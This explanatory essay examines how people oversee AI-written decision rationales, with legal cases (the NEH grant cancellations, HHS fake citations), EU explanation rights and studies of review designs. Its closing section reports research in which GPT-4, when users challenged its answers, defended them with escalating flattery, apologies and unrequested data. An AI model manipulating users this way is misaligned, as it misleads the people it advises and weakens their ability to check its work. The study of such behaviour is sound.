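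These sums assume that pay for a decision can't fall below zero. If reviewers paid a large fee in advance and earned it back through bonuses, the employer would avoid most of the cost, but few people would take such a job. Yin and colleagues prove that the cost grows without limit under any rule that rewards only accuracy, although their minimum for more complicated rules rises much more slowly. For a reviewer who values every euro equally, that minimum triples between the first and last rows of the table, while the bonus in the simple scheme grows a hundredfold. The model also assumes that people care only about money and effort, which the accountability experiments give some reason to doubt.

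Paying for accuracy is a form of outcome accountability, and the model shows why a manager can learn little from outcomes about how carefully someone checks a reliable AI. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 100 cases, compared with 61% for a reviewer who catches half of the AI's mistakes. If the manager asks about the process instead, both reviewers' files may contain equally fluent rationales.

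Yin and colleagues propose making the AI give a wrong answer in a few cases and paying a bonus only to reviewers who correct it. With planted errors in 5% of cases and a €10 bonus, the reviewer again chooses half effort, and the expected bonus is 25 cents per decision however reliable the AI is. The scheme works only if the employer knows the right answers to the planted cases and reviewers can't tell which cases are planted. There may be no agreed right answer on MIT Solve's subjective criteria. If the AI normally explains its advice, each planted error would also need a convincing narrative, which a language model could easily write.

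### What a loan officer can claim to have judged

Imagine a loan officer who can overrule the AI, unlike the consultants at the German bank. A baker wants to borrow €40,000 for a second oven. The AI recommends rejection, explaining that sales fell by 18% last year, that one hotel buys 60% of the bread, and that the forecast cash flow is only 1.1 times the repayments. It concludes that these risks outweigh the baker's clean repayment record.

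The officer checks the fall in sales against the accounts and recalculates the ratio from the AI's forecast. Both figures are correct. The officer then pastes the AI's paragraph into the file after the words "Having assessed the application, I conclude that". The officer has not opened a letter in the file explaining that the bakery closed for eight weeks last year for repairs.

| Part of the rationale | What the officer did | What the officer can truthfully claim |
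|---|---|---|
| Sales fell by 18% | Checked the accounts | "I confirmed this" |
| Cash flow is 1.1 times the repayments | Recalculated the ratio | "The arithmetic is right", but not "the forecast is sound" |
| One hotel buys 60% of the bread | Nothing | "The AI reported this" |
| The risks outweigh the repayment record | Read it and agreed | "I accepted the AI's weighting" |
| Implied: these reasons produced the recommendation | Had no way to check | Nothing |
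| Implied: the file contains no important evidence for approval | Did not look | Nothing |
| The bank should reject the loan | Signed, with the power to approve | "I made this decision" |

The officer made the decision and checked two figures, but did not assess the application. Eight weeks is about 15% of a year, so the closure could explain most of the fall in sales. If the AI based its forecast on last year's sales, the closure may also have lowered the cash-flow ratio. Both figures were correct but gave a misleading picture of the business.

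By Baum and colleagues' standard, the officer was in a position to know about the closure and is responsible for missing it. If the baker's surname also influenced the AI, the officer could not have learned that from the file. Any blame for it would more plausibly belong to the people who chose and tested the system.

An honest note would read: "I rejected this application on the AI's recommendation. I confirmed the fall in sales and the arithmetic of the cash-flow ratio. I did not check the hotel's share of sales or look for evidence in the baker's favour." This looks less defensible than the pasted paragraph, though a court might take a different view of both. But a manager can see from it what still needs checking.

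The officer could have claimed much more if they had phoned the baker. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses. They found that loan officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved when decisions used more soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to put into figures, such as an owner's account of a bad year. The baker would probably have mentioned the repairs, and the officer could then have weighed them before deciding.

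## Whether a machine-written rationale withstands legal review

A private organisation such as MIT Solve can usually reject an applicant without defending its reasons in court, but a government agency often can't. If a public lender had turned down the baker, a judge might have to decide whether the AI's paragraph counts as the lender's reasons. The answer depends partly on why the law requires reasons.

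*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) sorts the purposes of giving reasons by whom they serve. Having to give reasons should make decision-makers more careful, because people care how others will judge them. Giving reasons also treats the person affected as someone who deserves an answer, and helps that person contest the decision. It lets courts and the public hold the whole system to account, which makes people more willing to accept its authority.

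A written rationale used to be some evidence that an official had thought about a case, because writing one usually required thought. It was never proof, since officials could copy a standard paragraph. But a language model can now write a rationale that mentions the applicant's circumstances, cites the right rule and reaches the desired conclusion, for an official who has not opened the file. The rationale still gives the applicant an answer and the judge something to review, but it is no longer evidence that anyone deliberated.

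Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that AI explanations do little for the decision-maker or the person affected, but are very effective at strengthening the system's authority. They consider this dangerous because the explanations can build trust without making the system more trustworthy. A duty to explain can't make a model more careful, because the prospect of court review has no effect on it. Their argument is mainly about machines that replace human decision-makers. When a person still decides, the duty can make that person more careful, but much less so if they only have to sign what the model wrote.

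People affected by a decision may still be better off with AI text than with what agencies send now. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) points out that someone refused a public benefit often gets a form letter citing obscure criteria. A language model could instead explain, for example, that the medical evidence didn't rule out sedentary work, list the jobs still open to the claimant, and state what evidence an appeal would need. Caputo adds that the letter must give the actual reasons for the refusal, not a justification designed to discourage appeals.

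### Grounds given at the time

American courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The rule comes from SEC v. Chenery Corp., a 1943 Supreme Court case. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation, basing the refusal on earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal, and it would not consider the other grounds that the Commission's lawyers offered. The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld that second decision in 1947.

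If an official rejects an application in March and the agency's lawyers use a language model to generate a better explanation in September, a court applying the Chenery rule will disregard the new explanation. The rule is much weaker against text that a model writes before the official signs, because once the official adopts that text, it is the agency's stated ground at the time of the decision. This holds even if the text does not give the actual cause of the model's verdict, since the rule concerns the agency's grounds.

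Courts can also ask whether the agency looked at the evidence. Under State Farm, a 1983 decision, an agency's action fails review if the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". Suppose an MIT Solve reviewer rejected a project for lacking a prototype when an attachment described one. If MIT Solve were a federal agency, a court could overturn that rejection on this ground, however well the rationale was written.

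A judge would have more trouble discovering that a reviewer had agreed with a paragraph without thinking about it. Courts don't normally question officials about how they reached a decision unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. But they do sometimes refuse to believe a stated reason, as the Supreme Court did in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), when the evidence showed that the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived.

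The usual remedy under Chenery is for the court to send the decision back to the agency, which has to justify it again and may change its mind in the process. This remedy also depends on reasons taking effort to write. An official who only wants to keep the old result can use a language model to write a new rationale within seconds.

### ChatGPT and the cancelled grants

A federal court has reviewed a large set of AI-written reasons. In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh chose which grants to cancel. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026.

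McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes how Fox looked for further grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had not linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

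ChatGPT therefore wrote each explanation after its verdict, and some of the explanations give almost no reason. For a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, ChatGPT answered yes, summarised the project and added "#DEI". It also answered yes for a project on ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the grounds that they would provide insight into Jewish thought. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to cancel grants. This is speculation, and the words "at all" in the question may alone explain many of the answers.

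Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received a spreadsheet with these rationales but did not know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald saw that some were poor, and wrote to Fox that a grant should continue if its rationale showed no connection to DEI. Explanations are supposed to help by letting a reader notice a bad reason and object, but the reader also needs the power to correct the mistake. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected McDonald's advice, and McDonald's own email conceded that the decision was theirs.

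DOGE gave the grant holders different reasons, in a form letter with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version cited the agency's new priorities and claimed that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had broken them.

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none revealed the use of ChatGPT. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that the court could not review the cancellations without knowing who had selected the grants and how, and that reasons invented afterwards could not substitute for that information. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the evidence about ChatGPT.

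McMahon found the cancellations unlawful because they penalised grant holders for the viewpoints in their projects, discriminated on the basis of protected characteristics, and were made by DOGE without legal authority. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes McMahon's finding that DOGE "blatantly used protected characteristics as criteria for grant termination". McMahon permanently barred the government from giving the cancellations any effect, according to Middle Tennessee State University's entry *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

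None of these grounds makes a rationale invalid because an AI wrote it. DOGE would have lacked the authority to cancel the grants even if experts had written every rationale with care. The case therefore leaves open what would happen if an official with the proper authority adopted a well-written AI rationale for an otherwise lawful decision.

In a second case, the problem lay partly in the stated reasons. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services cited public health research to support new criteria for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Two of the seven cited articles appeared not to exist, and three did not exist in the journals named. Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", found the changes "likely arbitrary and capricious" and put them on hold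 while the lawsuit continues.

Despite the headline, the passages Techdirt quotes do not order the department to stop using AI. Cooper inferred from the errors that AI may have been involved, which is plausible but not established. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports a broader warning from former federal officials that courts may overturn agency actions that involved AI.

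Anyone can discover that a cited article doesn't exist by looking for it, but it is much harder to discover that a real article played no part in the decision it supposedly justified. Courts are therefore likely to catch invented sources in AI-written reasons first, and as models invent fewer of them, the remaining failures will be harder to detect.

### Whether reasons written afterwards are evidence

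Some scholars think the law should not ask for explanations of this kind at all. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, criticise proposals such as a lapsed Canadian bill that would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". They argue that the usual explanation software can't provide this because it generates its explanation after another model has made the prediction. They call such software "insincere-by-design" and its explanations "fool's gold".

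They make three objections. First, several explanations can fit the same decision, so any one of them is a poor guide to action. For example, a bank's model might have approved a rejected borrower if they had either earned more or asked for less. An explanation that mentions only income may send the borrower looking for a second job when a smaller loan would have been enough. Second, the explanations often fail to identify the actual reasons for a decision, which makes the decision harder to review. Third, blame usually depends on why someone acted as they did, so an explanation that doesn't give the real reason can't show whether blame is deserved.

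Babic and Cohen would rather use models that people can follow directly, such as a short decision tree, and accept that these are sometimes less accurate. This is realistic for a loan decision based on a few numbers, but less so for MIT Solve, because a short decision tree can't read a project proposal. A person or a language model would first have to turn the proposal into answers for the tree to use, and those answers would need reasons too.

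*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) defends the opposite view. It accepts that a model's rationale may not describe how the model reached its decision, but argues that accountability means judging the explanation someone offers, not a process that nobody can observe. Even a rationale written afterwards can show which values are used to justify the system's decisions, and auditors may be able to trace those values to its training.

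To test this, they trained versions of three fairly small models on statements that either followed or broke norms of fairness. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as what an assistant should do on discovering that its user is hiding an addiction from a partner. The rationales contained traces of the training. The unmodified models tended to appeal to safety and transparency, while those trained on broken norms more often justified their choices by self-interest, such as avoiding bad consequences.

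However, the researchers could also suppress or bring out the pattern with a system prompt, a standing instruction from whoever operates the model. An auditor who saw only the rationales might therefore blame the training for something the prompt caused, or miss the effect of the training. The researchers also knew what they had trained the models on, which an outside auditor often wouldn't.

The NEH case supports part of each view. More than a thousand of ChatGPT's answers survived, along with the question that produced them, and they helped show how DOGE had chosen the grants. They were useful for this whether or not they described ChatGPT's processing, because they showed what Fox had asked for and used. But a single rationale without the prompt would have revealed little, and grant holders could not have learned the method from the form letters. An AI-written reason can be good evidence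 of what an official had available when deciding. It is much weaker evidence of why the model gave its answer, and a court that confuses the two will be misled in the way Babic and Cohen fear.

### Reviewing the system as well as the text

Caputo argues that courts should rely less on explanations and more on audits of the AI. If agencies only had to explain an AI's outputs in familiar legal terms, courts would learn merely that "the agency can tell a good story about the system's outputs".

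Caputo discusses the danger of hallucinated rationales, which are plausible explanations that misstate why the system reached its decision or cite evidence that isn't in the record. Caputo proposes that explanations cite specific evidence, that someone check the citations against the record, and that the agency test claims about the deciding factors by seeing how the system treats similar cases. Checking citations would have exposed the missing articles in the pregnancy-prevention case. Discovering that a surname had influenced a loan decision would require comparing similar cases, and the tester would have to think of varying the surname.

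Caputo also proposes three changes to the law. An agency that relies on an AI system would have to add a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record. The dossier would cover how accurate the system is for different groups of people, how the agency tested it, what has changed between versions, and whether a human reviews its outputs and ever overrides them. It would also list the kinds of explanation the system can produce and their known limitations.

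The second change applies to model updates. Suppose an agency retrains a model that assesses disability claims, and the new version gives more weight to medical evidence and less to work history. Claimants now need different evidence to succeed, even though the written rule is the same. Caputo would require the agency to announce such a change and explain its expected effects.

Under the third, called "deference to audit", courts would presume the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had met set standards for testing and independent verification. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed.

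Caputo suggests testing whether officials really review the AI's recommendations by looking for people who approve them faster than anyone could read the file, or who never override them. Fast approval is the stronger evidence of poor review, because an official who rarely overrides a very accurate system may be checking carefully and finding little to correct.

Caputo acknowledges that all this could become one more layer of paperwork. American agencies already write at great length to protect themselves in court. A recent change to a single number in an air quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble. Caputo argues that one audit can cover many decisions, so the burden of oversight should grow more slowly than the number and complexity of the decisions. Caputo concedes that the proposal fails if this turns out to be false.

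A good audit still can't replace reasons in an individual case. It might show that a lending system is right 95% of the time, but not whether anyone read the baker's letter about the repairs. A dossier also doesn't help if officials use an AI that the agency never formally adopted. Fox used a general-purpose chatbot, and the government left the chatbot out of the record until the court ordered a fuller record.

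In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk also wants governments to justify whole systems, but to the public rather than to technical auditors. One example is a US policy, announced in March 2025, of using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk cites a report of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The government did not give the students evidence or explain how it used the AI. Even if each student had learned which post the AI had flagged, the public could not have judged whether the policy treated people fairly overall. Pamuk would require the government to justify in plain language how the system distributes benefits and burdens, based on standards set through politics. A student who wants a visa back would still need the reasons for that revocation.

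### European rights to an explanation

European law gives some people a right to an explanation from private companies as well as from the state. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

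The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

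The words "actually applied" make this test stricter than Chenery in one respect. A plausible paragraph that misstates how the system used someone's data would fail, even if the company wrote it at the time of the decision. But the customer can't tell from the text whether the paragraph is accurate, so enforcing the rule will often require a regulator or court to examine the system itself.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Pamuk objects that people would then learn what to change, but not why or whether the procedure is reliable. If a child protection system told parents to move home or give up alcohol to keep their child, they would have little choice but to obey. Usually, any of several changes would reverse a decision, so whoever chooses which one to mention also gains some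 power over how people live.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee sign off on each decision, but that may not be enough. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A company whose employee accepts every recommendation therefore has a weak argument that a person decided.

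The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with decisions that people make on an AI's advice. Article 86 covers uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness or sorting job applications. Someone significantly harmed by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. If the baker had applied for the loan as an individual, the loan officer's honest note would meet this demand better than the pasted paragraph, which omits the AI's role.

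Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them "to interpret a system's output". Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". A narrative explanation might help people interpret the output while making them less likely to override it, as it did for some of the MIT Solve reviewers. Because Article 14 concerns what people are able to do, compliance with it would not prove that an official had thought about a particular case.

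The Act's duties for these high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main ones, including Articles 13 and 14, until as late as December 2027. The GDPR is therefore the safer basis for demanding an explanation in December 2026, at least when a decision was fully or almost fully automated.

### How jurors judge doctors who used AI

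When a patient sues a doctor, the question is usually whether the doctor took reasonable care, not whether a written rationale meets a formal duty. In 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI and then harmed a patient. If the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not improve their judgement of the doctor in the same way.

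Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported a similar experiment in 2025, in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors were more likely to find against the radiologist if an AI had detected the problem than if it had also missed it. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

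Neither experiment varied whether the AI explained its advice, so they can't show how a narrative explanation would affect a verdict. A doctor who followed wrong advice could cite the explanation to show why the advice had seemed sound, while a patient whose doctor rejected correct advice could cite it as a specific warning that the doctor had read and ignored.

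## Ways of giving reasons that keep the decision open to scrutiny

Judges and jurors review a decision after it is made, but an organisation can act earlier by changing what the decision-maker sees and when. Researchers have tested several alternatives to presenting an AI's verdict with a one-sided case for it, though often with explanations much simpler than a language model's prose.

### Judging before seeing the advice

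The simplest change is to have an MIT Solve reviewer read the application and record "pass" or "reject" before seeing GPT-4's recommendation and reasons. The reviewer could then change the verdict. This order is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people stay too close to whatever they saw first. It is one of several designs that researchers call cognitive forcing. Others make people wait 30 seconds for the advice or ask for it, as Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards the New XAI*.

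Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs in 2021. According to Miller, the designs reduced overreliance slightly, but people did not perform significantly better with them and liked them least. The closest evidence on written reasons comes from the skin experiment, where primary care physicians deferred to the AI more often when they saw its diagnosis first, especially when it came with GPT-4V's reasons.

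The drawback is that people tend to keep a verdict they have already reached. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten sets of data on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people's judgement and was right, which happened in 21 of every 100 cases, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, which happened in 13 of every 100, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. So in every 100 cases, people missed about 14 chances to correct themselves and adopted about three of the AI's mistakes.

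Most people don't seem to form their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked articles with the help of an AI tool. Fifteen started from the tool's output, and seven looked for errors themselves first. An organisation that wants reviewers to judge first will probably have to require it, for example by hiding the AI's advice until the reviewer has entered a verdict. The file then contains a verdict that the AI's reasons can't have influenced, and anyone who reads it later can see whether the reviewer changed their mind.

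### Combining independent judgements

Berger and colleagues go further and never show people the AI's advice, so nobody has to work out whether it is good. In their procedure, called the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Let *h* be the probability that a person is right and *p* the probability that the AI is right. If there are two options and everyone's errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is:

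*hp* + *h*(1 − *p*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ph*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time and needs a second person in 38% of cases.

Across the ten datasets, the tree was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who received the AI's advice, and it did at least slightly better in every dataset. Four of the datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 versions. The tree was more accurate than people given 11 of these versions, about as accurate as those given two, and less accurate than those given the other three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task in which unaided people did hardly better than chance. Many of the explanations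 were heatmaps, highlighted words or examples of similar cases, so the comparison provides little evidence about narrative explanations.

When the AI was wrong, the tree was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with advice, because the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. People and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so their errors are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. The tree's advantage came from the AI's right answers, which the second person confirmed 71% of the time. This gain outweighed the missed errors because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but it would not where missing an AI error is much worse than rejecting a correct answer.

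The main drawback is the need for a second person. Berger and colleagues would have needed one in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and they suggest reserving senior staff for this role. For MIT Solve, the tree might save time. By a rough calculation from the 2024 figures, reviewers without advice disagreed with GPT-4 on about 46% of proposals. The tree would therefore need about 1.5 people per proposal, compared with the two MIT Solve normally uses.

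Requiring two people to pass a proposal that GPT-4 rejected on subjective criteria would still lose many proposals that people like. Unaided reviewers passed 76% of these proposals, so two reviewers would both pass about 58% (0.763²), or somewhat more because some proposals are easier to agree on. That is close to the 56% pass rate among reviewers who saw a bare "reject", and well above the 44.5% among those who also read a narrative.

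These results are all calculations. Berger and colleagues paired up judgements that people had already made alone, so nobody knew that an AI or a second person would also judge the case. People who did know might take less care. The tree also produces no reasons by itself. But if each person writes down a few, then whenever the first person is outvoted, the file will contain their sincere argument against the final decision.

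### Evidence for and against each option

For some decisions, people need more help than a second vote. Miller contrasts two advisers. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and then gives evidence for and against it. Prudence will do the same for any other option you propose, but never gives an answer. Miller calls this approach evaluative AI and argues that it suits how experts think. They use intuition to narrow the options and then look for evidence on each, and good experts also look for evidence against the option they prefer.

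In the loan example, the officer might say they were inclined to reject the baker. The system would then list the fall in sales as evidence for rejection and the letter about the eight-week closure as evidence against it. A narrative written to justify rejection could leave out the letter. Showing evidence on both sides is meant to keep the officer from fixating on one option, and because the system gives no recommendation, the officer cannot follow one blindly.

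Le and colleagues tested the idea on house prices. Participants saw six facts about a house and divided 100 points among a low, medium and high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence on it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence on all three prices without a prediction. The strength of a piece of evidence *x* for an option *h* was its *weight of evidence*:

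log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are very well built, but only 15% of other houses are. Being very well built then has a weight of log 4, which is positive and so supports a high price. A feature more common among the other houses would have a negative weight and count against a high price.

The group with evidence on all three prices made more accurate decisions than either of the others. It also relied less on wrong predictions than the group that saw the AI's prediction, though it missed slightly more of the right ones. But the researchers had balanced the three price ranges, so people could work out the AI's prediction by adding up the weights for each price. Some of the benefit may have come from doing this.

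*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. The 375 participants, all in Germany, estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. The evidence was SHAP scores, which GPT-4o also turned into text. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

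| Shown to participants | Error (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last row is closest to Miller's proposal and has the worst score, but the differences between the five groups could be due to chance (p = 0.154). The scores are noisy because each person made only four estimates. Evidence added a statistically clear 10 to 16 seconds per estimate, although participants did not report a heavier mental load.

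Only 57 of the 91 people who could request the evidence opened it for both sides in all four cases. Kornowicz made the evidence optional because showing it automatically might anchor people, but this also let them skip it. There was also little to gain from the AI's help, because its error of 0.178 was only slightly lower than that of people working without it. Le and colleagues did not test a group without AI, so their result shows an advantage over other kinds of AI support but not over working alone.

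Miller recommends the approach for important, fairly rare decisions made by accountable people who have time to explore the options. Neither experiment tested it under those conditions, and MIT Solve's screening, at two and a half minutes per proposal, does not meet them. Some evidence comes from written arguments. People judging answers to the Indian entrance exam accepted the fewest wrong ones when they saw arguments both for and against.

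Listing more options is different from giving the case for and against each one. The radiologists did worst with a list of five possible diagnoses. Such a list contains a brief case for each option and little against any of them. Two-sided text may also mislead, because a language model can write an equally fluent case for a strong option and a hopeless one, and readers may conclude that the decision is close.

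### Explaining the AI's uncertainty

An explanation can also focus on why the AI might be wrong. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people online to fact-check eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage, and could open the two documents it had used. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

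One group also read why the AI had reached its verdict. Another read which passages in the documents agreed or conflicted, and how this had raised or lowered the AI's certainty. The researchers hoped pointing out conflicts would reduce overreliance on the AI. A third group got no explanation beyond a sentence repeating the verdict and percentage.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
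|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right verdicts used | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

When the text explained the uncertainty, people used the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest right ones. The differences in overall use could be due to chance (p = .164). All three groups saw the verdict, so the experiment compared ways of explaining it. It did not test what happens when the AI expresses doubt without giving an answer.

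It is much clearer that either kind of explanation made people less likely to open all the evidence. They did not use noticeably more wrong verdicts, so they may have found what they needed in the explanation. But they could always choose "more research" as a safe option, which a loan officer with a queue of applicants doesn't have.

The uncertainty texts were also hard to use. The windmill text paired fragments such as "expended to" and "invested in building" and explained how each pairing changed the AI's certainty. One participant called some of these texts "very contradictory and confused". A clearer text might work better. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which short hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance.

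The placement of the evidence may matter more than the wording of the explanation. In this experiment, where the documents opened on the same screen, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, only 10–28% clicked on links to outside sources. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may also have taken fact-checking more seriously than the ordinary questions in those studies. An organisation could easily copy the layout by putting the baker's letter beside the AI's paragraph instead of in another folder.

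### Reasons linked to the record

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial and links each step of its rationale to the patient's record. A language model first turns the trial's rules and the record into logical conditions. It marks each condition as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy for missing information, or unresolved. A solver, a program that applies logic exactly, then derives the decision from these conditions. After that, a language model only puts the result into words.

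Alongside its decision, VERDICT shows the clinician the evidence for each condition, the assumptions the decision depends on, and the smallest changes that would reverse it. If a patient's kidney test is missing, for example, VERDICT may find the patient eligible on the assumption that the result is within the permitted range. An ordinary narrative could leave out that assumption, but VERDICT shows it, so the clinician can order the test or change the assumption and run the decision again.

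The researchers tested whether the stated reasons controlled the decision. They took patients whom ordinary language-model systems had rejected, edited the records to remove the stated reasons, and ran the systems again. The best system reversed its decision in 65.0% of cases and the worst in 26.6%. Some of the failures to reverse may be due to bad edits, since a clinician who checked a sample judged about 80% of the edits valid. With VERDICT, the decision must change when the conditions given as reasons change, because the solver derives the decision and the reasons from the same formulas.

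That guarantee doesn't cover the translation into formulas. In one test, VERDICT's answer differed from the official label in 59 of 363 cases. In 31 of them it had filled a gap in the record differently from the people who wrote the labels, and in ten it had misread the text. If a language model missed an MIT Solve applicant's attachment, the rejection would be wrong even though the logic that followed was flawless. But the reviewer might see "prototype: not found in the record, assumed absent", which is a better reason to look for a prototype than a sentence stating that there is none.

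Nobody has tested whether VERDICT helps people make decisions. One clinician compared its rationales with those of two other systems, on 16 cases each, without knowing which system had produced which. Against the first system, the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in 13 cases and the other system's in none. Against the second, the clinician preferred VERDICT's in 11 and the other system's in three. The records were synthetic and tidier than real ones. Preference is also weak evidence of scrutiny, because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them catch errors. The researchers warn that structured rationales "may appear authoritative" when a subtle error has entered earlier.

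A test on human decisions would have to include such errors. It could show clinicians the same wrong decision with a VERDICT rationale, an ordinary narrative or no reasons, and measure how often they found the mistake and how long they took. Even a good result would apply mainly to decisions with explicit rules. MIT Solve, for example, could write its prototype criterion as a logical condition, but not the question of whether a project is good enough for an outside judge.

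### Questioning the AI

A reader who doubts an explanation can often ask the AI about it with little effort, and the answer may point to a passage the reader missed. Asking also feels like a check on the explanation, as it would with a colleague who might reconsider.

A study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues suggests that questioning an AI about its answer can work badly. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. When the consultants asked for justification or pointed out problems, GPT-4 often made a stronger case for its original answer instead of correcting it.

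GPT-4's replies escalated, beginning with more statistics in support of the recommendation. If the consultants persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it combined appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its partnership with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it gave users large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested. An apology followed by new figures can look like a correction even when the conclusion has not changed.

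The number of participants differs between accounts. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers, so they may be a subset of the 244. Walsh doesn't report how often GPT-4 escalated or how many consultants gave in, so the study is better evidence that this happens than of how much harm it does.

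Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Downes adds that a business student might also defend a recommendation when a professor challenges it. This is a fair objection to calling every defence manipulation, because GPT-4 was right to keep its recommendation if it was sound. Newer models may change their answers more readily when challenged, but that would not solve the problem, because a model that does so will also change correct answers.

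Challenging an AI helps a reader judge its answer only if the AI reacts differently when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and, when challenged, defends its answer 80% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a defence should raise the reader's confidence only from 70% to about 73%. A reader who has just received two pages of new arguments will probably feel much surer than that.

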